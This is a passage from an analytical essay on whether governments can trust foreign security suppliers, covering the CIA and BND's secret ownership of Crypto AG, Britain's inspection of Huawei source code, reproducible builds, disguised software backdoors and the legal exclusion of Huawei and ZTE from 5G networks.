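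Peter Frutiger, a senior engineer at Crypto AG, went to Damascus to fix Syria's cipher machine. Wagner abruptly dismissed him for this in 1977, and Frutiger's colleagues could see that he had lost his job after making a customer's machine secure.

Clues also became public. In 1960 two NSA employees, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to Moscow and told a press conference that the United States was reading its own allies' messages. Martin named Italy, Turkey, France, Yugoslavia, Indonesia and Uruguay, among others. In a 1982 book about the NSA, the journalist James Bamford drew partly on Friedman's papers to describe an arrangement between the agency and Hagelin. Crypto AG dismissed this as a rumour meant to put poorer countries off buying good Swiss machines. In 1986 President Reagan justified bombing Libya by referring to intercepted messages between Tripoli and its embassy in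 East Berlin. The agencies expected his remark to do serious damage, but Dover and Aldrich found that it did surprisingly little.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Iran did not react to Reagan's remark at the time. Its suspicions probably came from several later episodes. In August 1991 Iranian intelligence sent its embassies a coded message asking whether Shapour Bakhtiar, a former prime minister living in exile near Paris, was dead. His body had not yet been found. The press then reported that Western agencies had read the message.

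In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, on his 25th trip to the country. He says his captors questioned him for five hours a day for nine months, strapped him to benches and threatened to beat him. The sales staff had been kept ignorant of the rigged machines, so Bühler could not reveal the secret.

Iran wanted $1 million to let Bühler go. The CIA tried to contribute, but the White House would not allow it, so the BND supplied the money through Crypto AG. Bühler returned in January 1993. The agencies thought it wiser to stay on good terms with him, but the company fired him within weeks and asked him to repay the bail. That November it paid him 250,000 Swiss francs in compensation but failed to include a confidentiality clause.

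Bühler spoke openly about his case. In March 1994 the Swiss journalist Res Strehle published a book about it, Swiss and Austrian television covered it, and former colleagues began to describe what they had seen at the factory. Crypto AG sued Bühler for saying that his interrogators might have been right. The two sides settled out of court in November 1995, shortly before engineers were to testify that they believed the machines had been altered. According to Der Spiegel, Bühler then stopped discussing the case.

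The Swiss federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995. They questioned several people, reported finding no irrefutable evidence against the company, and failed to establish who owned it.

On 10 December 1995, Scott Shane of the *Baltimore Sun* published an article based on interviews with former employees. Several engineers said their boss had made them change designs to match documents brought by mysterious visitors. Crypto AG answered with a two-page statement. *Balto Sun Followup* (Wayner, 1995) records that the company called the story "pure invention" and "old hearsay", and hinted that somebody had started the rumours to harass a firm that sold strong ciphers to independent countries.

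Some reporting at the time was wrong, which may have helped the company. Madsen wrote that the rigged machines sent their key with each message, but the CSE-280 is the only model known to have done so. A customer who tested another model would not have found the key in its messages, and might reasonably have concluded that the whole story was false.

Crypto AG eventually lost customers because of the publicity. By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts. But Iran, which had held a Crypto AG salesman for nine months on suspicion that the machines were rigged, resumed buying almost at once, according to the CIA's own history.

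### The BND leaves and the CIA stays

The Bühler affair frightened the BND, which also had other reasons to give up its share of Crypto AG. Germany had reunified and wanted a common European foreign policy, which was awkward while it was reading Italian and Greek messages. Crypto AG was also losing sales and needed subsidies. The BND agreed to leave in 1993, and the CIA became sole owner in June 1994.

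A one-page memorandum set out the terms of the separation, and in a second the CIA promised the BND that it would keep sharing what it learned from readable machines. According to the CIA's records, it kept this promise. But BND sources said that the CIA changed the algorithms, so the BND could no longer read the messages and had to get the material from Swedish intelligence instead. Dobson does not settle which account is true. If the BND sources are right, the BND could not read the machines without American help even after 23 years as joint owner.

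Crypto AG kept up its denials. When the BBC asked about Friedman's papers in 2015, the company, which the CIA still owned, replied that "whatever happened in the past, this is certainly not happening today", and that it had mechanisms to prevent it. The company closed in 2018 and sold its business to two new firms, one for Swiss customers and one for those abroad.

### What came out in 2020

In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed who had owned Crypto AG. They had obtained a 96-page CIA history of the operation and a collection of German officers' recollections. Dover and Aldrich trace these documents to a 1999 reunion of American and German intelligence veterans in Berlin, where some attendees were so proud of the operation that they decided to have it written down. The CIA produced its account about five years later. The BND thought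 it inaccurate and compiled its own.

Both sides wanted to look good, so their claims of success call for some caution. But they wrote partly to correct each other, and they still agree on the ownership and the rigging. Senior officials, including former NSA director Bobby Ray Inman, confirmed the material, and Swiss intelligence confirmed that the CIA history was authentic.

From the autumn of 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. The service collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the ciphers too, and it later obtained lasting access to this knowledge with American consent. The parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services published these findings on 10 November 2020. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case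 of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the committee's summary and some of the detail.

When the police began asking who owned Crypto AG, the head of the Swiss intelligence service and at most two colleagues already knew, but they did not tell the politicians responsible for them. The oversight committee received several briefings on the police inquiry in 1994, but the intelligence service told it nothing about the company. According to a fact sheet the committee received in 2007, many manufacturers built in weaknesses for some customers at the request of the United States and its allies, but the briefing did not cover Crypto AG.

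The committee found no evidence that the government had improperly influenced the police, but this finding is somewhat weakened because the intelligence service destroyed correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014 that it should have kept. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that government ministers learned of the affair only in the autumn of 2019. The committee judged that the cooperation with the Americans had been legal, and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. Customers had chosen the company partly because Switzerland was neutral, but Swiss intelligence benefited from the weak machines for the company's last 25 years.

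### Why the customers stayed

Buyers who relied on Swiss neutrality, the company's word, their own tests or the police would have wrongly trusted Crypto AG. But many buyers had good reason to suspect the truth and bought the machines anyway.

Jason Dymydiuk, an intelligence scholar at the University of Warwick, attributes this to the geopolitical pressures on customers, their limited resources, and the skill of the agencies' people inside the company. He argues that other operations would have failed under the same exposure.

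Geopolitics mattered because most governments worry more about some eavesdroppers than others. Dover and Aldrich think that competent Argentine cryptographers must have seen that the repaired machines were still weak, and that Argentina could live with the Americans reading its messages as long as Chile could not. They infer this from Argentina's behavior and cite no document in which an Argentine official makes the calculation. The policy would have been sensible enough until 1982, when Argentina went to war with Britain, a close ally of the United States. Dover and Aldrich say that Pakistan worried about India in the same way. The United States may also have applied direct pressure. Madsen reports an allegation that Pakistan received American military credits on condition that it bought its cipher machines from Crypto AG.

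Leaving Crypto AG was also expensive, because a government had to replace the machines in all its embassies and retrain the clerks. Nor could it be sure of finding anything better, because the intelligence agencies were also working to control or undermine other suppliers. The BND controlled several German makers. American and German intelligence placed undercover officers in or near Gretag, the Swiss rival, and when that failed, they spread damaging stories about its products. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, supplied NATO allies with machines almost free, so that European firms would have less reason to develop their own.

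Libya did leave Crypto AG, and bought from Gretag after 1986. The NSA's low success rate against new Gretag machines around 1980 suggests this was a good decision. But one industry expert told Madsen that the NSA had probably compromised Gretag as well. Libya had no access to the NSA's figures and could not have known whether Gretag was safer.

The insiders' skill is harder to assess because much of the evidence comes from histories the agencies wrote about themselves. Widman's visit to Buenos Aires was an impressive bluff, but the company fired Frutiger and Bühler in ways that were likely to raise questions, and then failed to pay Bühler to keep quiet. Since the operation survived these mistakes, it probably owed more to its customers' lack of alternatives than to the insiders' skill.

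### States that did not buy

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. In 1951 American officials considered letting Hagelin sell to the Soviet bloc to gather intelligence, but they doubted that Moscow would buy from somebody so close to the United States. Hagelin had licensed his M-209 machine to the US Army, which had some 140,000 of them by the end of the war. Even someone who knew nothing about ciphers could see this tie, and it was reason enough for suspicion nearly twenty years before the CIA bought the firm.

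Both countries could act on their suspicions because they could do without Western suppliers. American codebreakers found Soviet messages hard to read for much of the Cold War. Smaller states caught up slowly, but by 1996 a growing number were using ciphers they had developed themselves, and public-key cryptography had given them more methods to choose from. Developing their own ciphers did not guarantee security, though. In the 1960s the NSA had doubts about buying Crypto AG because it believed most of the company's customers would leave their messages exposed even without rigged machines.

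Switzerland was unusual among Crypto AG's customers because it apparently always received strong machines. The oversight committee attributed this to the Swiss authorities' ability to inspect the devices and influence their design, which it thought possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. It concluded that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers.

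The committee's own findings show that buying from a Swiss manufacturer did not guarantee secure equipment. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, the defence ministry discovered that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large companies. SRF identified the firm as Omnisec and reported that its customers included the Swiss intelligence services. The ministry took steps to address the problem. By then Swiss intelligence had spent about a decade studying how Crypto AG's ciphers had been weakened, and the committee noted that this knowledge could also help to find weak ciphers in equipment that Swiss customers had bought.

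## What inspecting Huawei's code could and could not establish

The Swiss oversight committee doubted that a government could inspect a foreign supplier's equipment closely enough to rely on it. Britain tried to do so for more than a decade with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff looked for security flaws in the products Huawei sold to British operators. This was the most thorough known attempt to settle distrust of a supplier by inspection.

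### Who had access to what

Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who could read the products' source code and reported flaws to Huawei's developers, the operators and the government. Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, quotes a rule requiring all staff to hold Developed Vetting, the most detailed British security clearance. He asks whether the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could exploit. This is speculation, but Swiss intelligence did use its knowledge of Crypto AG's machines to exploit their flaws.

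In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded in 2014 by creating an Oversight Board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Outside auditors checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was directing the work of Huawei's code-inspection centre.

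### Whether the inspected code was the running code

Network equipment runs a binary, which a program called a compiler produces from source code and which people cannot easily read. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, point out that reviewing the source gives no protection if somebody alters the program while compiling or distributing it. In 2020 it emerged that attackers had added malicious code to SolarWinds' Orion software, which US government agencies used, while it was being built from source.

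A software build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same compiler and other tools gets exactly the same binary. If Huawei's builds are reproducible, inspectors can compile the code they have read and compare the result with the binary on an operator's equipment. If the two match, the inspectors have established binary equivalence, and what they learned from the source code applies to the network.

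If the build is not reproducible, the binary compiled from the inspected source can differ from the shipped one even when everybody is honest. Suppose the two differ in 10,000 places. Nearly all of these may be harmless, but a backdoor might need only a few bytes and could be among them. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to analyse the shipped binary itself, which access to the source was supposed to make unnecessary.

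Timestamps are the most common cause of harmless differences, because many tools write the current date into the program. The folder used for the build, the order in which a disk lists its files, and random numbers can also change the result. Developers of Debian, a free operating system, began removing such differences in 2014. They build each package twice, setting the second machine's clock 18 months ahead and changing about 30 other conditions. By 2021 they could reproduce more than 95% of over 30,000 packages.

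In 2018 the Oversight Board described a trial in which Huawei and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) tried to rebuild four products from source code. So far they had managed to match only one to the version on general release, and no British operator had installed that version yet. After more than seven years of inspection, HCSEC still could not show that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

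Huawei's engineers later made progress. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that intercepts a build's requests for values such as the date and returns a fixed answer. On three large Huawei systems, it helped raise the share of verified output files from under half to 100%, and the company was using the method on 239 products. Verified files are not always identical, because some differences, such as those caused by digital signatures, have to stay. The engineers count a file as verified if they can explain those differences.

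As Shi and colleagues describe it, the auditors receive a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which contains the source code and the compiler. They run the build and compare the result with the released version. The package also includes some precompiled proprietary libraries, which the auditors cannot trace back to source. The comparison also would not expose a rigged compiler if it were used for both builds, because it would insert the same backdoor into both binaries. A known countermeasure is to repeat the build with a second compiler that the auditors trust.

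Inspectors also need to know which source code to rebuild. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between repeating a build with known inputs and the harder task of recovering those inputs from the finished binary alone. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the compiler inside a processor's sealed trusted execution environment to tie the binary to its source. A host state that distrusts imported processors would then have to trust the maker of the processor that ran the compiler.

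### What the Oversight Board reported

In its first three annual reports, the board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In July 2018 it downgraded its assessment to "limited assurance". Two reasons were the failure to match source code to binaries and Huawei's poor control of software from other companies. Some security-critical components from those companies were due to lose support in 2020, although the Huawei products containing them would stay in use longer.

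In March 2019 the board reported no material progress. It also reported that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, developers have to find and repair every affected copy, and with this many they will probably miss some.

The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy data from one part of memory to another. Unsafe versions of these functions do not check that the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite adjacent memory and sometimes take control of the machine. The code called safe versions more than 5,000 times and unsafe versions more than 600 times. This count understated the unsafe calls, because some lines redefined a "safe" function to call the unsafe one.

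The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But the board thought the risks of future Huawei products would be difficult to manage until the company fixed its engineering, and it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei's planned $2 billion overhaul would succeed.

The next report came out in October 2020, a few months after Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. HCSEC had found critical flaws in fixed broadband equipment, and attackers could reach these flaws from the user's side of the network. The board blamed very poor code and an old operating system. British operators had to take extraordinary measures to protect themselves, and Huawei's fix introduced another major problem. In 2021 the board could still give only limited assurance.

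The counts are damning, but the board published no equivalent figures for Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main Western competitors. Huawei says in its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* that no other telecoms supplier's products face as much outside testing. If so, its worse reputation may be partly due to closer scrutiny. A host can tell from the reports that Huawei's engineering was bad, but not how much worse it was than the alternatives.

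The NCSC's judgement about Chinese interference covers only the defects that the inspectors found, and they could have missed a carefully hidden backdoor. Chinese intelligence could also have exploited flaws that Huawei had introduced by accident.

### Why a bug and a backdoor can look alike

An unsafe function labelled as safe could be sabotage, but a tired programmer with orders to remove every unsafe function could have written the same code to satisfy an automatic check.

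Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) describes an even smaller example. Somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the source code for the Linux operating system and added two lines that looked like routine error checking. In C, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, while "= 0" sets it to zero. The added code used "= 0" on the calling program's user number, so any program that called the altered function with a particular invalid combination of options would have become user 0, the administrator, and gained complete control of the computer.

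A developer, Larry McVoy, caught the change because it had no record of approval. C programmers make the same mistake by accident, so the best evidence that this one was deliberate is the missing record and the break-in. The Oversight Board criticised Huawei for failing to keep track of its code and components, so HCSEC could not have relied on the company's records to expose a similar change.

Security researchers call a backdoor disguised as a mistake a "bugdoor". GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, wrote in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a good backdoor can be "indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake". Inspectors can find and fix such a flaw like any other bug, which protects the network whatever the programmer intended, but they cannot tell whether the supplier put it there on purpose.

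Automated tools have made backdoors with more obvious effects easier to find. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs and compares how the program reacts to similar ones. If thousands of wrong passwords produce an error message and one opens a session with full privileges, the tool flags that one. It found all 17 backdoors in the researchers' test set, in an hour and a half on average, while an older tool found four. The researchers ran the tool ten times on each backdoor, and 14 of the 170 runs missed the backdoor.

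Kokkonis and colleagues warn that their tool is very unlikely to produce the input that triggers a backdoor protected by cryptography. Their study also excludes weakened ciphers, so a tool like theirs would probably have missed the rigging in most of Crypto AG's machines.

### Claims of actual covert access

In February 2020 American officials went beyond warning about what Huawei might do and told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had kept secret access to lawful-interception interfaces for more than a decade. Phone companies must provide these interfaces so that the police can tap calls. According to the newspaper's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *U.S. Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*, manufacturers must build them without any way to get in themselves unless the operator consents.

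Robert O'Brien, the US national security adviser, said on the record that the government had evidence that Huawei could covertly access telecom networks, as SiliconANGLE reported in *US says it has proof Huawei can spy on governments* (2020). The government did not publish the evidence, but it had shared details with allies, apparently including Britain and Germany, in late 2019, according to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*. The officials would not say whether they had ever seen Huawei use this access.

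Huawei first replied that its employees were not allowed into a network without the operator's explicit approval. This describes a rule, but the allegation was about what Huawei could do. Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, argued that a company official had in effect conceded that Huawei had this ability. Huawei then sent a fuller statement, which The Register printed in *Uncle Sam* (2020), saying that it had never covertly accessed a network and could not do so. Without the American evidence, outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts.

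Interception systems can also be a weakness when the supplier has done nothing wrong. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecoms companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The agencies did not attribute the breaches to any supplier.

The reports about Vodafone's Italian business rest on better evidence, because the Bloomberg investigation that TechCentral carried in April 2019 drew on internal Vodafone security briefings from 2009 and 2011. In 2011 testers found that Huawei's home routers ran telnet, a service for controlling a device remotely. Vodafone asked Huawei to remove it and Huawei said it had, but further tests showed that telnet could still be started. Huawei then refused to remove it completely, because it needed the service to configure and test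 the routers.

Vodafone's own documents called this a backdoor. Its security chief, Bryan Littlefair, was most worried that Huawei had agreed to remove the code, then tried to hide it. Publicly, Vodafone said that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access and that Huawei had fixed the flaws, as Reuters reported in *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*. Huawei called telnet a common maintenance function and denied concealing backdoors. Both companies had commercial reasons to downplay the matter, but telnet was common in routers at the time and nobody has shown that Huawei misused it. The documents do establish that Huawei gave Vodafone a false assurance about its software, and that Vodafone found out by retesting the product.

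At the Dutch operator KPN, the worry was about Huawei's staff. Before KPN handed over management of its Huawei mobile equipment, it asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks. Computer Weekly's *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks* describes Capgemini's secret 2010 report, which the newspaper *de Volkskrant* obtained in 2021. According to the report, six Huawei technicians at KPN's headquarters could listen to any call on the network, which had 6.5 million subscribers. Huawei could also reach the network's core from China, in breach of its agreements with KPN.

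Capgemini could not establish whether or how often Huawei had listened in on calls because nobody had kept records of it, according to Daily Excelsior's *Huawei may have listened in phone calls on Dutch mobile network*. KPN decided against handing over full management. When the story came out, KPN said it had found no evidence of eavesdropping, as City A.M. reported in *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report*, and Huawei denied ever spying. KPN's statement is weaker than it sounds, because the network kept no logs that could have contained such evidence. Reading Huawei's source code would not have helped, because the technicians got in through accounts and tools that came with their jobs.

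The most serious allegation came from Bloomberg, which reported in 2021 that a Huawei software update had infected an Australian operator's equipment in 2012. The update reportedly recorded all the traffic passing through the equipment and sent it to China, then deleted itself after a few days. Nearly two dozen former security officials confirmed they had received briefings about the breach, and seven described the evidence in detail. They said Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the Huawei technicians who maintained the network. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew.

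Two of the sources named Optus as the operator, but Optus said it knew nothing of the incident. TPG, which had also used Huawei equipment, had never heard of it. Huawei replied that operators control when they install updates and that nobody had produced tangible evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. Investigators had recovered only fragments of the malicious code and reconstructed the rest from informants and intercepted conversations, which they could not publish. The number of officials makes the story hard to dismiss, but many of them may have been repeating the same Australian briefing.

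According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA broke into Huawei's networks to look for links to the Chinese military and for ways to exploit the company's products in other countries. Huawei often points out that the operation produced no public proof against it. In November 2026 an American jury convicted the company of fraud, conspiracy to steal trade secrets and sanctions violations, as Le Maistre (2026) reported in *Huawei convicted of fraud, IP theft, but not organised crime*. The verdict gives buyers a reason to doubt Huawei's word, but those crimes are different from secretly entering customers' networks.

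### What Britain's access bought

Other customers could get a more limited inspection. In March 2019 Huawei opened a Cyber Security Transparency Centre in Brussels, where the phone companies that buy its equipment can review source code (Chan, 2019, *Huawei opens Brussels security lab in bid to reassure EU*). Huawei says the centre can handle five testing projects at a time. A visiting team can find flaws there, but it still has to establish that the code it reviewed matches the binary in its own network. Britain's resident inspectors took years to do that for even one product.

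Canada relied less on inspection alone. Since 2013, its programme has combined laboratory tests of Huawei and ZTE equipment with limits on its use, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme kept designated products out of sensitive parts of the networks and limited operators' outsourcing of network management to those suppliers. These limits would have reduced the danger that Capgemini found at KPN, whether or not the equipment's code was sound.

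Britain's access did have practical value. HCSEC found serious flaws that operators could then guard against, and gave the government an unusually detailed picture of how Huawei wrote software. The access also let Britain press Huawei for better engineering. Shi and colleagues do not credit HCSEC for their work on verifiable builds, but pressure from government inspectors probably helped bring it about.

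The centre never publicly reported finding a backdoor. This is some evidence in Huawei's favour, particularly against the idea that its products were full of crude backdoors. The evidence is weaker for the years in which the inspectors could not match the source code to the binary. Even a perfect match would have covered only one version of the software, and operators kept installing new ones. The inspectors also could not learn from the code what Huawei would do if the Chinese government ordered it to send British operators a malicious update.

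## How governments came to exclude Huawei and ZTE by law and ownership

In 2018 the Australian government began to judge Huawei by whether the Chinese government could compel it to act against its customers and whether Australia could prevent this, instead of by whether its equipment had a flaw. A supplier fails this test if a foreign government could compel it and Australia could not prevent it from complying, even if inspectors have never found anything wrong with its products.

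The Australian Government (2018) announced the result on 23 August in guidance to phone companies, which have a legal duty to protect their networks. It warned that they might fail in that duty if they used vendors likely to receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law". An extrajudicial direction is an order that a government gives without going through a court.

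The guidance named no company or country, but Huawei said the Australian government had told it that neither it nor ZTE could supply 5G technology. Engadget (2018) reported that Huawei called this extremely disappointing for consumers and pointed to nearly 15 years of safe service in Australia. A clean record is good evidence of how a company has behaved, but it has little bearing on what the company would do under a future order.

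### How Australian officials tried to design safeguards

Simeon Gilding's team at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, wrote pages of measures meant to stop a capable state from getting into Australian networks through a supplier, but concluded that the measures would not work. Gilding described this work in a January 2020 article for a Canberra think tank's website, reprinted in The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2020* (2020).

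The team also asked what it could do as an attacker with the power to direct a 5G equipment supplier, and whether anyone could stop it. It concluded that it could do a great deal undetected. If someone did find out, it could plausibly deny it, and the victim would already have spent billions on the equipment.

Breaking into a phone network is normally difficult because the attacker has to find an unpatched software flaw, and often several. A supplier's engineers already have access because operators pay them to maintain the equipment. An intelligence agency that can give those engineers orders does not need to break in, which Gilding says cuts the cost of access to zero.

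He weighs what he says an intelligence professional would: China's ability to compel its suppliers, the opportunity that Huawei's popular equipment offers, and the intent China has shown by hacking foreign networks on a large scale. He has no complaint about the quality of Huawei's products.

Gilding does not describe the measures his team considered or how each one failed, so outsiders cannot check the exercise. His agency itself breaks into foreign networks, so its expert opinion on what an attacker could do is well informed, but that opinion is not evidence that China had done any of this through Huawei.

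### Why 5G made the question harder

Engineers traditionally divide a mobile network into a core and an edge. The core checks customers' identities, routes their calls and data, and handles billing. The edge consists of the radios and other equipment that connect phones to the core. An operator could therefore buy radios from a supplier it did not fully trust and buy the core from somebody else.

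In 5G, functions that used to need dedicated machines run as software on general-purpose servers, and operators can move this software closer to customers to shorten delays. In its guidance, the Australian government predicted that sensitive functions would gradually move out of the protected core until the distinction between the core and the rest of the network disappeared. It said it had found "no combination of technical security controls that sufficiently mitigate the risks".

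In Britain, Parliament heard testimony that the distinction between core and edge would survive there because the country's geography called for a different network design. Gilding replied that geography was irrelevant, and that a network which kept every sensitive function in the core would lose the speed and savings that justified building it. But he conceded that many early 5G services were only new radios at the edge. The British argument was reasonable for the networks of 2020. But operators keep this equipment for years, so it made sense to plan for the design those networks were supposed to adopt later, as the Australians did.

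Constant software updates also make any inspection out of date. Gilding adds that an emergency update is a particularly good time for an attack, because even security-cleared staff would have trouble spotting a top intelligence agency's malware while the network was down and customers were complaining.

If customers encrypt their messages properly, whoever controls the network can't easily read or alter them. But encryption can't stop the people who control the radios from shutting the network down. Gilding considers this the more serious danger and says it already exists in 4G, so this part of his case doesn't depend on any change in network design.

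### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to request such help. Neither article mentions network equipment or backdoors.

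Huawei argues that the law does not let the government make it spy. In 2018 it gave American regulators a declaration by two lawyers from Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm. They argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities order an equipment maker to plant a backdoor, that intelligence agencies must respect companies' lawful rights, and that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Clifford Chance, a London law firm, reviewed the declaration but said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

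Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, objected that the declaration assumed China's laws could restrain the Chinese state. A Chinese company that received an improper order would have no independent court to appeal to. Gilding largely agrees, and thinks it unreasonable to expect Huawei to refuse a direction from the Communist Party, whether or not a law backs it.

If Clarke is right, Article 7 matters less than either side has claimed. Chinese agencies could have pressured Huawei before 2017, and repealing the article would not reassure anyone. Nobody has published an order to Huawei under Article 7, but the article requires secrecy, so the lack of a published order is little evidence that none was issued. To be trusted, Huawei would have to prove that it could defy its own government, and ordinary good behaviour can't prove that.

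### What ownership adds, and how ZTE differs

Huawei says its employees own it. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1% of the parent company, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of staff. In 2019 Clarke and the economist Christopher Balding argued that the employees own only a contractual right to share in profits. If the union works like other Chinese unions, which answer to the Communist Party, the state might be said to control the company. Huawei rejected this.

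Crypto AG's customers would have learned almost everything they needed from knowing who owned it. Ownership matters less for Huawei, because a government can compel a private company in its own territory just as it can a state-owned one.

ZTE is more directly linked to the government than Huawei, because its largest investor has state-owned companies among its shareholders. It also has a worse record of giving false assurances. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to breaking American sanctions by shipping equipment to Iran, accepted penalties of up to $1.19 billion, and promised to discipline the employees responsible. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had paid most of them full bonuses and lied about it, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. The department lifted the ban that July, after ZTE had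 paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

Britain treated Huawei and ZTE differently even before 5G. In April 2018 the NCSC advised British phone companies that they could not adequately reduce the national security risk of using ZTE's equipment. Huawei had an inspection centre in Britain, but ZTE did not.

In the sanctions case, ZTE gave a government a specific promise, broke it and concealed the breach. This does not show that ZTE spied on its customers, but it gives a buyer more reason to doubt the company's word than anything in the National Intelligence Law does.

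### The exclusions and their costs

The United States first restricted federal purchases. Section 889 of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in August 2018, bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely substantially on Huawei or ZTE technology. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such technology, even if the contract doesn't involve that technology. Private operators could still buy from Huawei with their own money.

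The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, gradually closed that gap. In 2020 it stopped operators from spending federal subsidies on the two companies' products. In March 2021 it put both on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and in November 2022 it stopped authorising their new equipment for sale in the United States.

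Congress also required subsidised operators to remove the Huawei and ZTE equipment they had already installed, and set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse the smaller ones. Most of the operators claiming reimbursement were small rural companies that had chosen the equipment because it was cheap. The FCC calculated the reasonable cost of the work at $4.98 billion, so for years it could pay only about 40% of each approved claim. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024.

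Britain at first tried to contain the risk. In January 2020 it excluded high-risk vendors from the core of 5G networks and from sensitive sites such as military bases, and limited them to 35% of the rest. The NCSC accepted that China could order Huawei to act against British interests. It agreed with Australia about the risk of compulsion but, unlike Australia, thought a network could be built to withstand it. Gilding thought the cap conceded the argument, because a government confident in its safeguards would not need one.

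The decision lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and manufacture chips, even in foreign factories. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that Britain's restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

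The American Legion (2020), a US veterans' organisation, published an opinion article attributing the reversal to anger over China's handling of COVID-19. Members of the governing party had been pressing for a rethink since March, so the politics had shifted. But the sanctions gave the government a technical reason it had lacked in January. They also let the American government make a Chinese product harder for Britain to trust without anyone finding a flaw in it.

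European Union governments agreed on a set of non-binding recommendations, the 5G toolbox, in January 2020. The toolbox recommended that they assess how far a foreign state could interfere with each supplier and keep high-risk suppliers out of critical parts of the network. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had used legal powers to restrict or exclude suppliers.

Germany negotiated with its operators, which agreed in July 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network, but can keep antennas and other hardware. This follows from treating the software that controls the equipment as the main danger, but it leaves Germany relying on Chinese hardware for as long as the antennas last.

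Australia has kept its rule. In new guidance, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), part of the Home Affairs department, repeats that no set of technical controls will remove the risk completely. But it accepts that some exposure to extrajudicial directions may be unavoidable because a few companies dominate the supply of certain components, and it asks operators to reduce the risk as far as they can. When outsiders manage part of a network, the operator should be able to cut off their access at any time, log everything they do and audit them often. Australia still has no list of banned vendors or countries, so in principle the test applies to any government that can direct a supplier.

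The cost of going without Huawei is disputed. Gilding cites a study that Huawei commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics, which estimated that excluding Huawei could cost Australia up to $12 billion of GDP by 2035. He says that nobody has done an independent analysis, and that a fair one would count the safeguards a government would need if it let Huawei in, and the chance that prices would rise once Huawei had driven out its competitors. These are real omissions, but Gilding offers no estimate of his own.

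### Europe's attempt to write the test into law

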